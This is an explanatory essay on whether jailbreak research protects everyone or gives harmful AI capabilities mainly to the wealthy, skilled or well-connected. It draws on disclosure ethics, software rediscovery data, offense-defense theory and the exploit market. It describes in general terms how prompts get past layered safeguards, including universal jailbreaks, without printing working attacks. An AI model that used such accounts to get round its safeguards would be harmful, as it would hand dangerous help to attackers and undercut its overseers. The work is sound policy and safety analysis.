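# Jailbreak research and unequal access to harmful AI capabilities

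## What jailbreak research is and what is being weighed

Jailbreak research is the search for ways past the safeguards of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in order to measure or repair those safeguards. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As in the study of locks and software flaws, a researcher who finds a weakness has also made a tool for exploiting it, which works for as long as the weakness lasts. Defenders of the research say that finding a weakness leads to a repair, which protects everybody. Critics answer that the tool mainly benefits people with money or technical skill. Whether the critics are right depends on several facts and at least one moral question, and people on both sides often use the same words to mean different things.

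### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with seriously harmful tasks, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. The UK government uses the word more loosely, for "the protections in place to make sure AI behaves as intended". The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage.

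To see how the layers differ, suppose a cookery school runs an assistant that will discuss any dish except those set for this year's exam. Refusal training teaches the model to decline when a student asks for an exam recipe. A safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stops any message that looks like one of the recipes. In account monitoring, someone later goes through the logs and closes the accounts of students who keep trying. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists measures of all three kinds for its model Claude Fable 5, along with controls on who may use what.

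Real safeguards have a harder job than the school's because an honest request and a harmful one can be identical. Someone looking for holes in a company's code, for example, may want to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic writes that for much of this work the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a model can rarely check. Anthropic therefore sets Fable 5's classifiers to also block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls the safety margin.

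A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. It doesn't involve entering the developer's computers or changing the model, though the word suggests a break-in. The school's assistant could already produce the recipes, and a jailbreak is a form of request that its safeguards fail to stop. Where there are several layers of safeguards, a jailbreak has to get past every one that would stop it. For example, it fails if the model answers but the classifier blocks the answer. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, points out that such attacks need only the public prompt interface and no access to the model's internals, so anyone with an account can try one.

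MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines the term more broadly to include changes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. This method is available mainly to people who have a copy of the weights, which anyone can download if the model is "open-weight". It requires its own skills and resources, and most of the debate about jailbreak research concerns jailbreaks that use prompts.

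Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour, while a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Breadth matters because a harmful project usually has many steps, and a technique that works on all of them saves the attacker from finding a new one for each. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023. It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Narrow jailbreaks can still have large consequences. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged narrow jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

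### Who does the research, and what comes out of it

Government institutes, academics, companies and hobbyists all look for jailbreaks, and they produce different things. UK AISI publishes aggregate figures but has mostly shared its results privately with governments and developers, which gives outsiders nothing to use.

Academic work usually ends in a paper, and its writers decide how much to disclose. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports results but leaves out the prompts that worked, because its writers judged that the exact wording would help attackers more than research. Researchers can request the full material. The developers had no advance notice of the paper, because it identified no new technical flaw. Other projects produce a dataset or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts for comparing models. If the prompts are public,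 attackers can read them too.

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its test attacks from these contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations. The company keeps the test items private and publishes each model's score. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards against chemical misuse in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

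Hobbyists tend to publish the prompt itself. *Blind Compliance* (2026) examines a jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it and calls his work jailbreaking research, and notes that jailbreaks circulate freely in enthusiast communities. But some people hoard new jailbreaks, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. "Jailbreak research" can therefore mean a confidential memo to a developer or a public prompt that anyone can copy, and an argument that is sound for one may be wrong about the other.

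### Total access, unequal access and protection

Harmful access is the ability to get an AI system's help with harmful tasks its safeguards are meant to block. Participants in the debate conflate how much of this access exists, who has it, and who is protected from harm.

The number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much harmful capability people can get from AI models. It leaves out capability gain (also called uplift), which is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw before any other tool would have been dangerous. Today the same answer would not help an attacker, since every scanner detects the flaw. How much harmful capability people can get also depends on which models they can reach,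 and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that the model with the weakest safeguards largely determines this for everyone.

Reducing the number of people with access to a harmful capability can make that access less equal. Suppose a hundred people want a model's help with something harmful and forty can get it: ten because they can pay specialists, and thirty because they copied a prompt from a forum. If the developer repairs the flaw behind the forum prompt, access falls from forty people to ten, which looks like progress, but the share held by those who can pay rises from a quarter to all of it. If somebody had published the specialists' method instead, all hundred would have equal access, but that hardly seems better for the people they might harm.

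The remaining quantity is how protection is distributed among those people, who can be harmed by someone else's use of AI even if they never use it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so a claim that repairs protect "every user" covers far fewer people than a claim that they protect everyone. Protection also depends on the model. UK AISI found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly with the developer, the type of harmful request and whether the weights are open. Outside the model, protection depends largely on who can prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to help equip cyber defenders before offensive capabilities become widely available,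 but a hospital with old software and no security staff will presumably get that help late.

These quantities are easy to confuse. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a paper on an automated method for finding jailbreaks, is unusual in naming justice among its ethical aims, which it describes as spreading the benefits of safety broadly and not concentrating risk on vulnerable people. Both parts of this description concern protection and leave open whether it matters who gets to use the jailbreaks.

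### What "wealthy or skilled" covers

The complaint that jailbreaks favour the wealthy or skilled puts at least three advantages into one phrase: money, technical skill and institutional standing.

Money buys attempts, computing power and other people's time, and sometimes little of it is needed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four models tested cost under $300 each to break. Repeated attempts can raise the chance of success well above the single-attempt rate. If attempts were independent, twenty tries with a 5.7% chance of success each would succeed at least once about 69% of the time, and twenty with a 1.4% chance each about 25% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real attempts are not independent (a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones). They also assume attacks as good as those from Gray Swan's contests,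 which take skill to produce.

Institutional standing, meaning a recognised employer, a verified identity or the right acquaintances, can make a jailbreak unnecessary. Under a restricted-access programme, a developer gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer safeguards. Even ordinary access to the strongest models can depend on standing. In 2026, for example, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos to a small number of organisations. Standing can also give access to withheld research. *ADVERSA* leaves two test objectives out of its public version and offers summaries of them only to "verified AI safety researchers". Standing also helps researchers report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they have needed personal contacts inside companies to draw attention to their findings, an option that most researchers lack, and that even a well-connected organisation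 has no guarantee of a fix.

These advantages need not go together, since a rich criminal may have no vetted account and a doctoral student who has one may have no money. The scales the industry is drafting to rate the severity of jailbreaks do not distinguish between them, because the scales were built to measure difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the same score, hardest to discover, to jailbreaks that take heavy spending, elevated access or specialised infrastructure. That is reasonable for a team deciding what to patch first, but the score does not show which people the difficulty keeps out.

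Finding a jailbreak, reusing one and acting on the answer take different technical skills. The skill needed to find a jailbreak depends on the target. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on UK AISI's testing, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Reusing someone else's jailbreak may take no more than copying it, or it may take a practised user who steers the model at every turn. Acting on the answer takes expertise in a field such as chemistry or network security. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance in its tests does not show that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

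Publishing a jailbreak prompt saves others the work of finding it. They may still need skill to use it, and whether they need to understand the chemistry themselves depends on how good the model's answer is. Developers are no longer confident that models can't make up for missing expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

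### Where the positions part

Someone who finds a jailbreak can follow one of three broad rules. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw in usable detail without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means reporting it privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. Non-disclosure means keeping the details secret, either because the finder hoards them or because a contract with the developer forbids publication.

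According to the protective view, jailbreak research makes everyone safer, including people who could never have found a jailbreak themselves, because it lets developers fix flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. According to the distributive objection, the research gives harmful access mainly to people with money, skill or standing while others bear the risk, and this inequality counts against the research. Few authors state that objection in full, and this wording is a reconstruction from several partial statements. Supporters of open publication agree that unequal access is a problem but blame secrecy for it, because insiders lose their advantage if everyone can read the jailbreak.

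One disagreement is about who can use jailbreaks. The objection about unequal access has a factual basis if each jailbreak takes weeks of expert labour, but it loses much of that basis if anyone can copy a prompt that works.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, told The Spokesman-Review that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". Both can be true if developers fix particular vulnerabilities while attackers keep finding new ones. In that case, how much protection a finding provides depends on how long the fix lasts.

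No test of a model can show whether it matters morally how access to harmful capabilities is distributed. Someone could accept that only the rich can jailbreak a system and still deny that the poor are wronged by lacking an equal chance to build a weapon.

The remaining disagreement is over the combined effect of disclosure on access and protection. Publishing a jailbreak can alert every developer whose model shares the flaw, but it also gives the jailbreak to attackers who had not found it. Anthropic cites the long-held view in software security that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. However, software vendors can often fix a known bug permanently, and it is much less clear that AI developers can do the same with a jailbreak.

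## The view that jailbreak research protects everyone

The protective view rests on four claims: developers can't repair a flaw that nobody has found, one repair protects everybody, attackers would have found the flaw anyway, and the public can't judge a product's safety if nobody outside the company tests it. Researchers usually defend a paper with one or two of these, so the full argument given here combines claims from several sources.

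### The argument step by step

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), which reported jailbreaks of GPT-4, Claude 2 and the open-weight model Vicuna, argues that "finding problems is a prerequisite to fixing them" and that it is better to learn about problems from research now than from failures in deployed systems later.

Computer security researchers make the same case for offensive research, the study of attacks. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) says that this research aims to understand attacks before attackers do and to build stronger defences, and that it also shows which defences work in practice. A developer with three layers of safeguards around a model can't be sure that they hold until someone capable has tried to get past them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*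 (2026) accepts that strong defences require understanding attackers, but recommends that researchers favour work that helps defenders more and keep the attacking components behind access controls.

A repair can benefit everyone who shares the model. The leading chatbots run on their developers' servers, so when a developer retrains a model or adjusts a classifier, the change can reach every user without anyone having to buy or install anything. In the cookery school, a repaired assistant refuses the exam recipe both to the student who would have paid for that jailbreak and to the one who would have copied it from a friend. Their honest classmates get a fairer exam even if they have never heard of jailbreaks. Burglar alarms, by contrast, mostly protect the people who can afford them. The claim that repairs protect rich and poor alike is an inference from how developers deliver their models,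 though *ContextualJailbreak* comes close to stating it in its aim of spreading the benefits of safety broadly.

The inference fails for open-weight models. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that nobody can patch these models centrally. People run their own copies, and a copy downloaded before a fix keeps the flaw.

Critics point out that the research also produces tools for attackers. Supporters answer that determined attackers would find the flaws without help, so the research gives them little, and fixing the flaws takes away something they would have had. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites a related argument from earlier work on security tools. Restricting such tools, according to this argument, can block their benefits more than their harms, because criminals can buy equivalents on black markets that law-abiding people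 can't use.

The claim about public judgement concerns people who depend on a product but cannot test it. If nobody outside the company looks for flaws, these users have only the company's word that the product is safe. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists transparency for users among its reasons for publication. Its researchers found 31 flaws in PDF readers and reported them all to the vendors before publishing.

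This argument supports less disclosure than it may seem to. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs to know how often their safeguards fail, and it can learn that without seeing a working jailbreak. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that public reports include aggregate results, system versions, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples. But outsiders can't fully check a score without seeing the test behind it. Happe and Cito quote a paper by Zhang and colleagues that defends releasing its code by arguing that "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility".

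### How papers justify themselves

Many papers on jailbreaks include a short ethics statement explaining why the researchers thought it right to publish. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), about a program that automatically generates jailbreak prompts, affirms "the necessity of full transparency". It gives two main reasons for expecting little harm: effective handwritten prompts already exist, and any team with "the dedication and resources" could use similar techniques to exploit language models maliciously.

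That last claim covers only teams with dedication and resources, who, according to the distributive objection, already have the advantage. Publication helps them little and everyone else more, so the claim shows at most that publishing does not increase the danger from strong attackers. As precautions, the researchers told the companies whose closed models they had tested about the work before publishing it, and they offer the prompts only to people with verified educational email addresses. This restriction falls short of full transparency and makes access depend on belonging to a university.

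Two papers from 2026 made opposite decisions about releasing similar material. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* provides a database of attack features and prompt templates, and calls its release "essential for defenders". OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had been sent technical reports on 21 January, but the disclosure process was still under way when the paper was submitted. *ContextualJailbreak* shares its database of successful prompts only with the affected developers. Both papers hold that defenders need the material, but they disagree about whether "defenders" means the companies that can change the model or anyone who builds and studies safeguards.

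*ContextualJailbreak* also concedes that attackers may adapt its high-level ideas. It promises to restrict further release if evidence of net harm appears, but that would not affect copies already in circulation.

Other statements appeal to what attackers already have. *Blind Compliance* argues that few people outside enthusiast communities study the jailbreaks that circulate there, so a paper offers more to security researchers than to would-be misusers. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack that identifies anonymous participants in interviews for an Anthropic project. Its author reasons that the attack needs no special infrastructure or advanced skill, so motivated attackers may already be using it, but also gives this low barrier as a reason to withhold prompts and step-by-step techniques. The two positions are compatible, because news that an easy attack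 exists tells capable attackers little, while a recipe would help many people who would never have worked it out.

An ethics statement can also record a procedure without giving a reason. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) criticizes the phrase "we obtained approval" for telling readers that a committee agreed but not why. *GPTFUZZER*, for example, lists "ethical clearance" among its precautions against misuse, but the review board confirmed only that the study did not need its approval because it involved no human subjects.

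Happe and Cito studied such reasoning in a neighbouring field, the use of language models to attack computer systems. The June 2025 version of their study covers 16 papers describing 15 prototypes. They found the papers by following citations from surveys and two early papers. Most of this work aims at penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses.

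The papers discussed ethics for 13 of the 15 prototypes. The most common justification, in 60% of the papers, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. A fifth described their prototype as too unsophisticated for real use. Two cited evidence that attackers already use language models, and two offered transparency as a justification. Only three gave concrete advice on detecting or remedying the attacks.

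Happe and Cito call it "ubiquitous" for papers in the sample to argue that penetration tests are essential but expensive and that automation could help. Researchers who make this argument want wider access to security testing, so they see it as a benefit that more people can carry out attacks, assuming the new attackers will have permission. But a tool that lets a small charity test its own network also lets a petty criminal probe that network for weaknesses, and the argument about cost doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

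Happe and Cito also found ethics sections that were hard to reconcile with the results. One paper reported complete success in five of ten simulated networks and partial success in nine, but its ethics section played down the danger because the tool had only five exploits. The sample is small, and Happe and Cito have a stake in the question, since three of the papers are partly their own and they lean towards releasing tools. Counting the reasons given also doesn't show how good those reasons are.

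### Whether attackers would find the same flaw anyway

The claim that attackers would find a flaw anyway can be partly tested, at least for ordinary software. Rediscovery is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Governments care about it because they keep some flaws secret for spying and want to know how long it will be before others find them.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates how often zero-day vulnerabilities are rediscovered. The estimate draws on a private collection of these vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use before the vendor learns of them. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), gives the RAND figures as 5.76% rediscovered over a year and less than 1% over 90 days or less. The Intercept (2017) reported 40% over the full 14 years of the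 collection. A steady 5.76% a year would compound to about 56% over 14 years, so the one-year figure can't simply be extended to longer periods. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of Black Hat conference slides to which Ablon contributed.

Herr and colleagues reached a higher estimate from a different kind of record. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, and found 340 such cases, or 12.7%. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

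These are corrected figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes soon after the first version of *What You See Is What You Get* appeared. The revision removes, among other things, duplicates generated by Google's testing software and repeat reports from the same person, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

Herr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two studies to data and method. RAND studied flaws from a stock of working exploits whose holders had kept them private, and flaws that stay private for years may well be harder to find than the average bug. *Taking Stock* used records of bugs already reported to the software's makers, often in products whose makers pay outsiders to find them.

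The studies also counted different events. RAND looked for flaws that had become public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected, in The Intercept, that this misses cases where a criminal group or another state finds the same flaw and keeps quiet, which are the collisions that worry critics of government stockpiles. *Taking Stock* misses those cases too. It covers only the period between the first report and the public patch, because after that people have little reason to report the flaw again. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, though the short observation window probably accounts for some of this.

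Both estimates are therefore probably too low. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher before we could say that someone else would soon have found a typical serious software flaw. The software evidence is against the claim that "they would find it anyway" if that means finding the same flaw within a year.

A low rediscovery rate also weakens the case for repair. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses how the US government decides whether to reveal software flaws it knows about. It observes that officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to reveal a flaw if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough. Likewise, if nobody else would have found a jailbreak, repairing it only removes a danger that the researcher created.

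Defenders of this view can instead make the weaker claim that attackers would have found some other way in. This seems more plausible for jailbreaks, given that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. But if there are always other ways in, closing one of them protects people less.

Software researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing flaws makes software more secure. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) recounts that Eric Rescorla modelled the rate at which flaws were found in two web servers as roughly constant, as one would expect if the supply never ran down, and concluded that finding and fixing them may not improve security much. Ozment and Schechter later studied 15 releases of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and found that reports of its foundational vulnerabilities became less frequent. So old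 code seems to improve, though slowly (the median flaw lasted at least 2.6 years), and new code brings new flaws. Developers also replace AI models often. Researchers would need to measure gains in robustness, rather than rely on evidence from software, to know whether repairs to AI safeguards add up in a similar way.

A single average rediscovery rate from software also won't fit all jailbreaks. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, found that the probability of rediscovery differed significantly between types of vulnerability. If an enthusiast can find a prompt in an afternoon, other enthusiasts will presumably find it too. A universal jailbreak that took specialists weeks is less likely to be found again, so the rediscovery argument is probably weakest for the jailbreaks that would do the most damage if misused.

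### What decides whether publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked which features of a field make published knowledge more useful to defenders than to attackers, and whether AI has those features. They considered only the effect on misuse and set aside the other benefits of open science. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI had delayed in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI's critics, and to some extent OpenAI itself, had borrowed arguments from computer security.

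Shevlane and Dafoe use the term **counterfactual possession** for whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or from one another. They clearly would have for jailbreaks that already circulate on forums, but for a new automated method it depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors" and want researchers to consider wrongdoers as a whole, which directly answers the kind of claim *GPTFUZZER* makes about dedicated teams.

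They also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Instead, they say, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is sensible advice for future papers, since otherwise each paper could be used to excuse the next. It seems too strict for prompts that hobbyists have already posted, and defenders can fairly reply that no academic norm will take those down.

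The same factor applies to defenders, since an outside researcher adds little if the developer would have found the flaw itself. Shevlane and Dafoe thought large technology companies would often be the most likely to discover a relevant insight on their own. UK AISI's results suggest that AI developers still miss many flaws, or at least release models before fixing them.

How much an attacker gains from a published paper depends on their ability to use it. Attackers who can't understand or apply the paper gain nothing, and neither do those who could have written it themselves. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The form of publication affects who falls in that zone. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were close to having it themselves, while code helps less capable people, and a ready-made tool may help people with almost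 no skill.

Many jailbreak researchers publish the general idea and withhold the prompt. On this analysis, doing so means that fewer people gain, but those who do are a more skilled group. Critics of unequal access will object to this. Defenders will reply that the aim is to keep the number small, and that an attacker still needs expertise to act on the answer from a successful jailbreak. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* turns this factor into a practical test of whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

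**Whether a fix exists** matters because a warning helps little if nobody can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often completely patch a software flaw within weeks. Biologists who publish how to make a dangerous virus may be describing something for which no vaccine is possible. Jailbreaks fall between these two cases. Developers can usually block a particular jailbreak, but the underlying weakness may lie in how the models work, in which case no superficial change would remove it.

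Defenders can answer that a safety classifier may catch attacks that the model itself doesn't resist. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this kind of reply and gave two reasons for caution about detection: attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and a detector may be too expensive or raise too many false alarms to deploy. Anthropic's safety margin causes some false alarms, because it blocks some innocent requests to stop harmful ones.

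Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem. Only the developer can fix a specific flaw in a closed model, so reporting it privately may achieve nearly as much as publishing it. Publication is more useful when the aim is a general defence that outside researchers could help invent.

The view that jailbreak research protects everyone is strongest when a single fix can reach every user. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that no simple, fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Every affected building would have needed new locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. By contrast, a company that runs a website can change its code once, and every visitor gets the new version.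 A developer can update a model on its own servers in the same way, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model have to be replaced one by one, like the locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that this "cannot be assumed" for AI research. They argue tentatively that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which a software update can't fix. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice.

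Defenders of jailbreak research have a good reply here. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly considering research that gives attackers a new capability, such as a better text generator. A jailbreak of a hosted model exploits a defect in a product that its owner can change, so it is closer to a software flaw than to an imitated voice. If the owner's repair holds, it can stop the model from producing the fake voice or the pathogen instructions, so society doesn't have to adapt to them. This reply works only if the repair comes before attackers get what they want, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can repair every copy.

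## The view that unequal harmful access counts against it

Until a repair arrives, a jailbreak is useful to whoever has it, and the distributive objection is about who that is. No author seems to have stated the whole argument, but it can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. Safeguards withhold a harmful capability from everyone who uses the model.
2. A jailbreak returns that capability to people who can find, buy or operate one.
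3. Those people usually have other advantages already.
4. The people they are likely to target are less able to defend themselves.
5. So research that supplies jailbreaks shifts power towards people who already have it, as well as exposing others to more risk.

### Which steps have named supporters

Two papers support the claim that safeguards withhold capabilities from everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a system which judges only the content of a request will refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures "blunt instruments". For example, restricting what a model reveals about virology might hinder students and scientists as well as a bioterrorist. The claim has exceptions, such as a developer's own staff and members of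 restricted-access programmes.

Bernardi and colleagues also say that jailbreaks can get past many existing safeguards, though the jailbroken model may be less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made models much less capable, while the best had little or no such effect. If the best jailbreaks are also the hardest to find, skilled attackers get more answers and better ones.

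Work on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, supports the claim about existing advantages. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether someone can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. They argue that people with more resources could gain in all three, and could use large groups of agents to run influence campaigns or overwhelm public consultations. Agents may also negotiate against one another, so one user's better agent can directly leave another user worse off. But Sharp and colleagues think that cheap, widely available agents could also reduce existing disadvantages, and that technical skill may matter less as interfaces improve. Their argument is about agents in general, and applying it to jailbreaks is part of the reconstruction.

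The closest published complaint about fairness is that a model's answers are moderated differently depending on how people reach it. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and their APIs, which let developers connect their own software to a model. An AI judge classified 18% of each model's website answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. Lipphardt and colleagues describe this as a two-tiered system that depends on technical expertise and financial resources.

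That evidence is fairly weak. The study collected one answer per statement from each interface, and a second AI judge agreed with the human raters only 14% of the time about which ChatGPT answer was more moderated. The complaint that ordinary users miss out on information also differs from the distributive objection, which is that other people get the means to harm those users.

Most writing about unequal access to AI is about people missing out on its benefits. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that differences in hardware, internet access and skill will keep some groups from benefiting from language models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of a divide between "haves" and "have-nots", on the assumption that assistants benefit the people who have full access to them. The distributive objection can't simply borrow this reasoning, because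 someone who can't get an AI's help with blackmail has not been wronged. The objector has to argue that people with better access gain a way to hurt others, so the objection depends on the claim about victims.

No one writing about jailbreaks clearly defends that claim, and it isn't true of every attack. For example, a criminal gang may prefer to extort a rich company even though it has a large security team. The best evidence for the claim comes from commercial spyware.

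### How dangerous capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model of who gets a dangerous capability first. It concerns the cost of compute, the computing power that goes into training an AI model. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets by spending *i* dollars as

p = f(i)

where *f* depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how efficiently training turns computation into performance. Both improve over time, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* each year. This has two consequences:

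- **The access effect:** a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys better performance, so the leaders improve too.

Costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes $100 million of compute at today's efficiency, and efficiency rises tenfold every few years. A developer that spends $10 million will have the capability after one such period, a company that spends $1 million after two, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after four. By that fourth period, the developer's $10 million will buy what $100 billion would buy today, and the developer may have found other dangerous capabilities that the hobbyist can't reach. Large investors therefore tend to get dangerous capabilities before everyone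 else.

Pilz and colleagues write that this lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because the leaders stop improving while others catch up, and grows if the leaders also increase their spending, as they have in the past. They add that even a small lead can be worth a lot in zero-sum competition, such as a lawsuit or some kinds of financial trading.

The model supports the objector's claim that well-resourced people gain new capabilities first, but Pilz and colleagues see the delay before a capability spreads as time to prepare rather than as an injustice. While few developers have the capability, governments can oversee them more easily, and the leading developers may be able to use their better models to build defences. This may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may remain easier than defence. On this view, some inequality of access protects people, at least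 for a while.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They then relax this assumption. Someone with little money can use a leading model through an API, where its developer can apply safeguards, or can download an open-weight model.

Jailbreaks that use prompts mostly concern the first of these routes. The user doesn't have to pay for training, so access depends on how hard it is to get past the safeguards. A hobbyist with a working prompt could have the capability immediately instead of waiting for compute to become cheap. In this respect, a jailbreak can make access more equal between people who train models and people who don't.

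The two effects may also apply to jailbreaks, though the original model doesn't cover them. As techniques circulate, a particular AI model becomes easier to break, while a well-funded team can use the same techniques to reach newer and more capable models first. But training rarely becomes less efficient, whereas a developer can patch a jailbreak and make access difficult again. Wider access may therefore never come, which would be good for the people at risk even though it would leave access unequal.

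### What a market for rich buyers looks like

The closest precedent for what objectors fear is the trade in software exploits, which are working methods of attacking software through a flaw. Brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them. The most valuable are "zero-click" exploits, which take over a phone without its owner doing anything.

The advertised prices have risen a great deal. *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the broker Zerodium tripled its offer for a full takeover of an up-to-date iPhone from $500,000 to $1.5 million in 2016. More recently, Crowdfense, another broker, has offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits, according to ForkLog. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian firm, was offering up to $20 million for either and said the end user was "a non-NATO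 country". These are maximum offers, not records of sales.

Few people can buy at these prices. Paganini, in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, names surveillance firms and intelligence agencies as frequent users of phone exploits. ForkLog notes that brokers don't tell the phone's maker about the flaw, so it stays usable. Phone makers also pay for reports of flaws, but usually less. Apple's reward for a zero-click exploit is $2 million, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

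Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, shows what such buyers can do. NSO says it sells only to licensed government agencies, to help them fight terrorism and serious crime. But WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on 1,400 devices, some of which it said belonged to journalists, human rights activists and political dissidents. A US judge found NSO liable, as Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reports.

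One of the best-documented victims is Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist with asylum in Britain. Pegasus infected two of his iPhones in 2018 after he received text messages that appeared to come from organisations such as DHL. Two months later, two men followed him and one punched him in the face. The High Court in London found a compelling basis for concluding that Saudi Arabia or its agents were behind the hacking, and ordered the kingdom to pay him £3 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia ordered to pay £3m to UK dissident targeted with Pegasus*.

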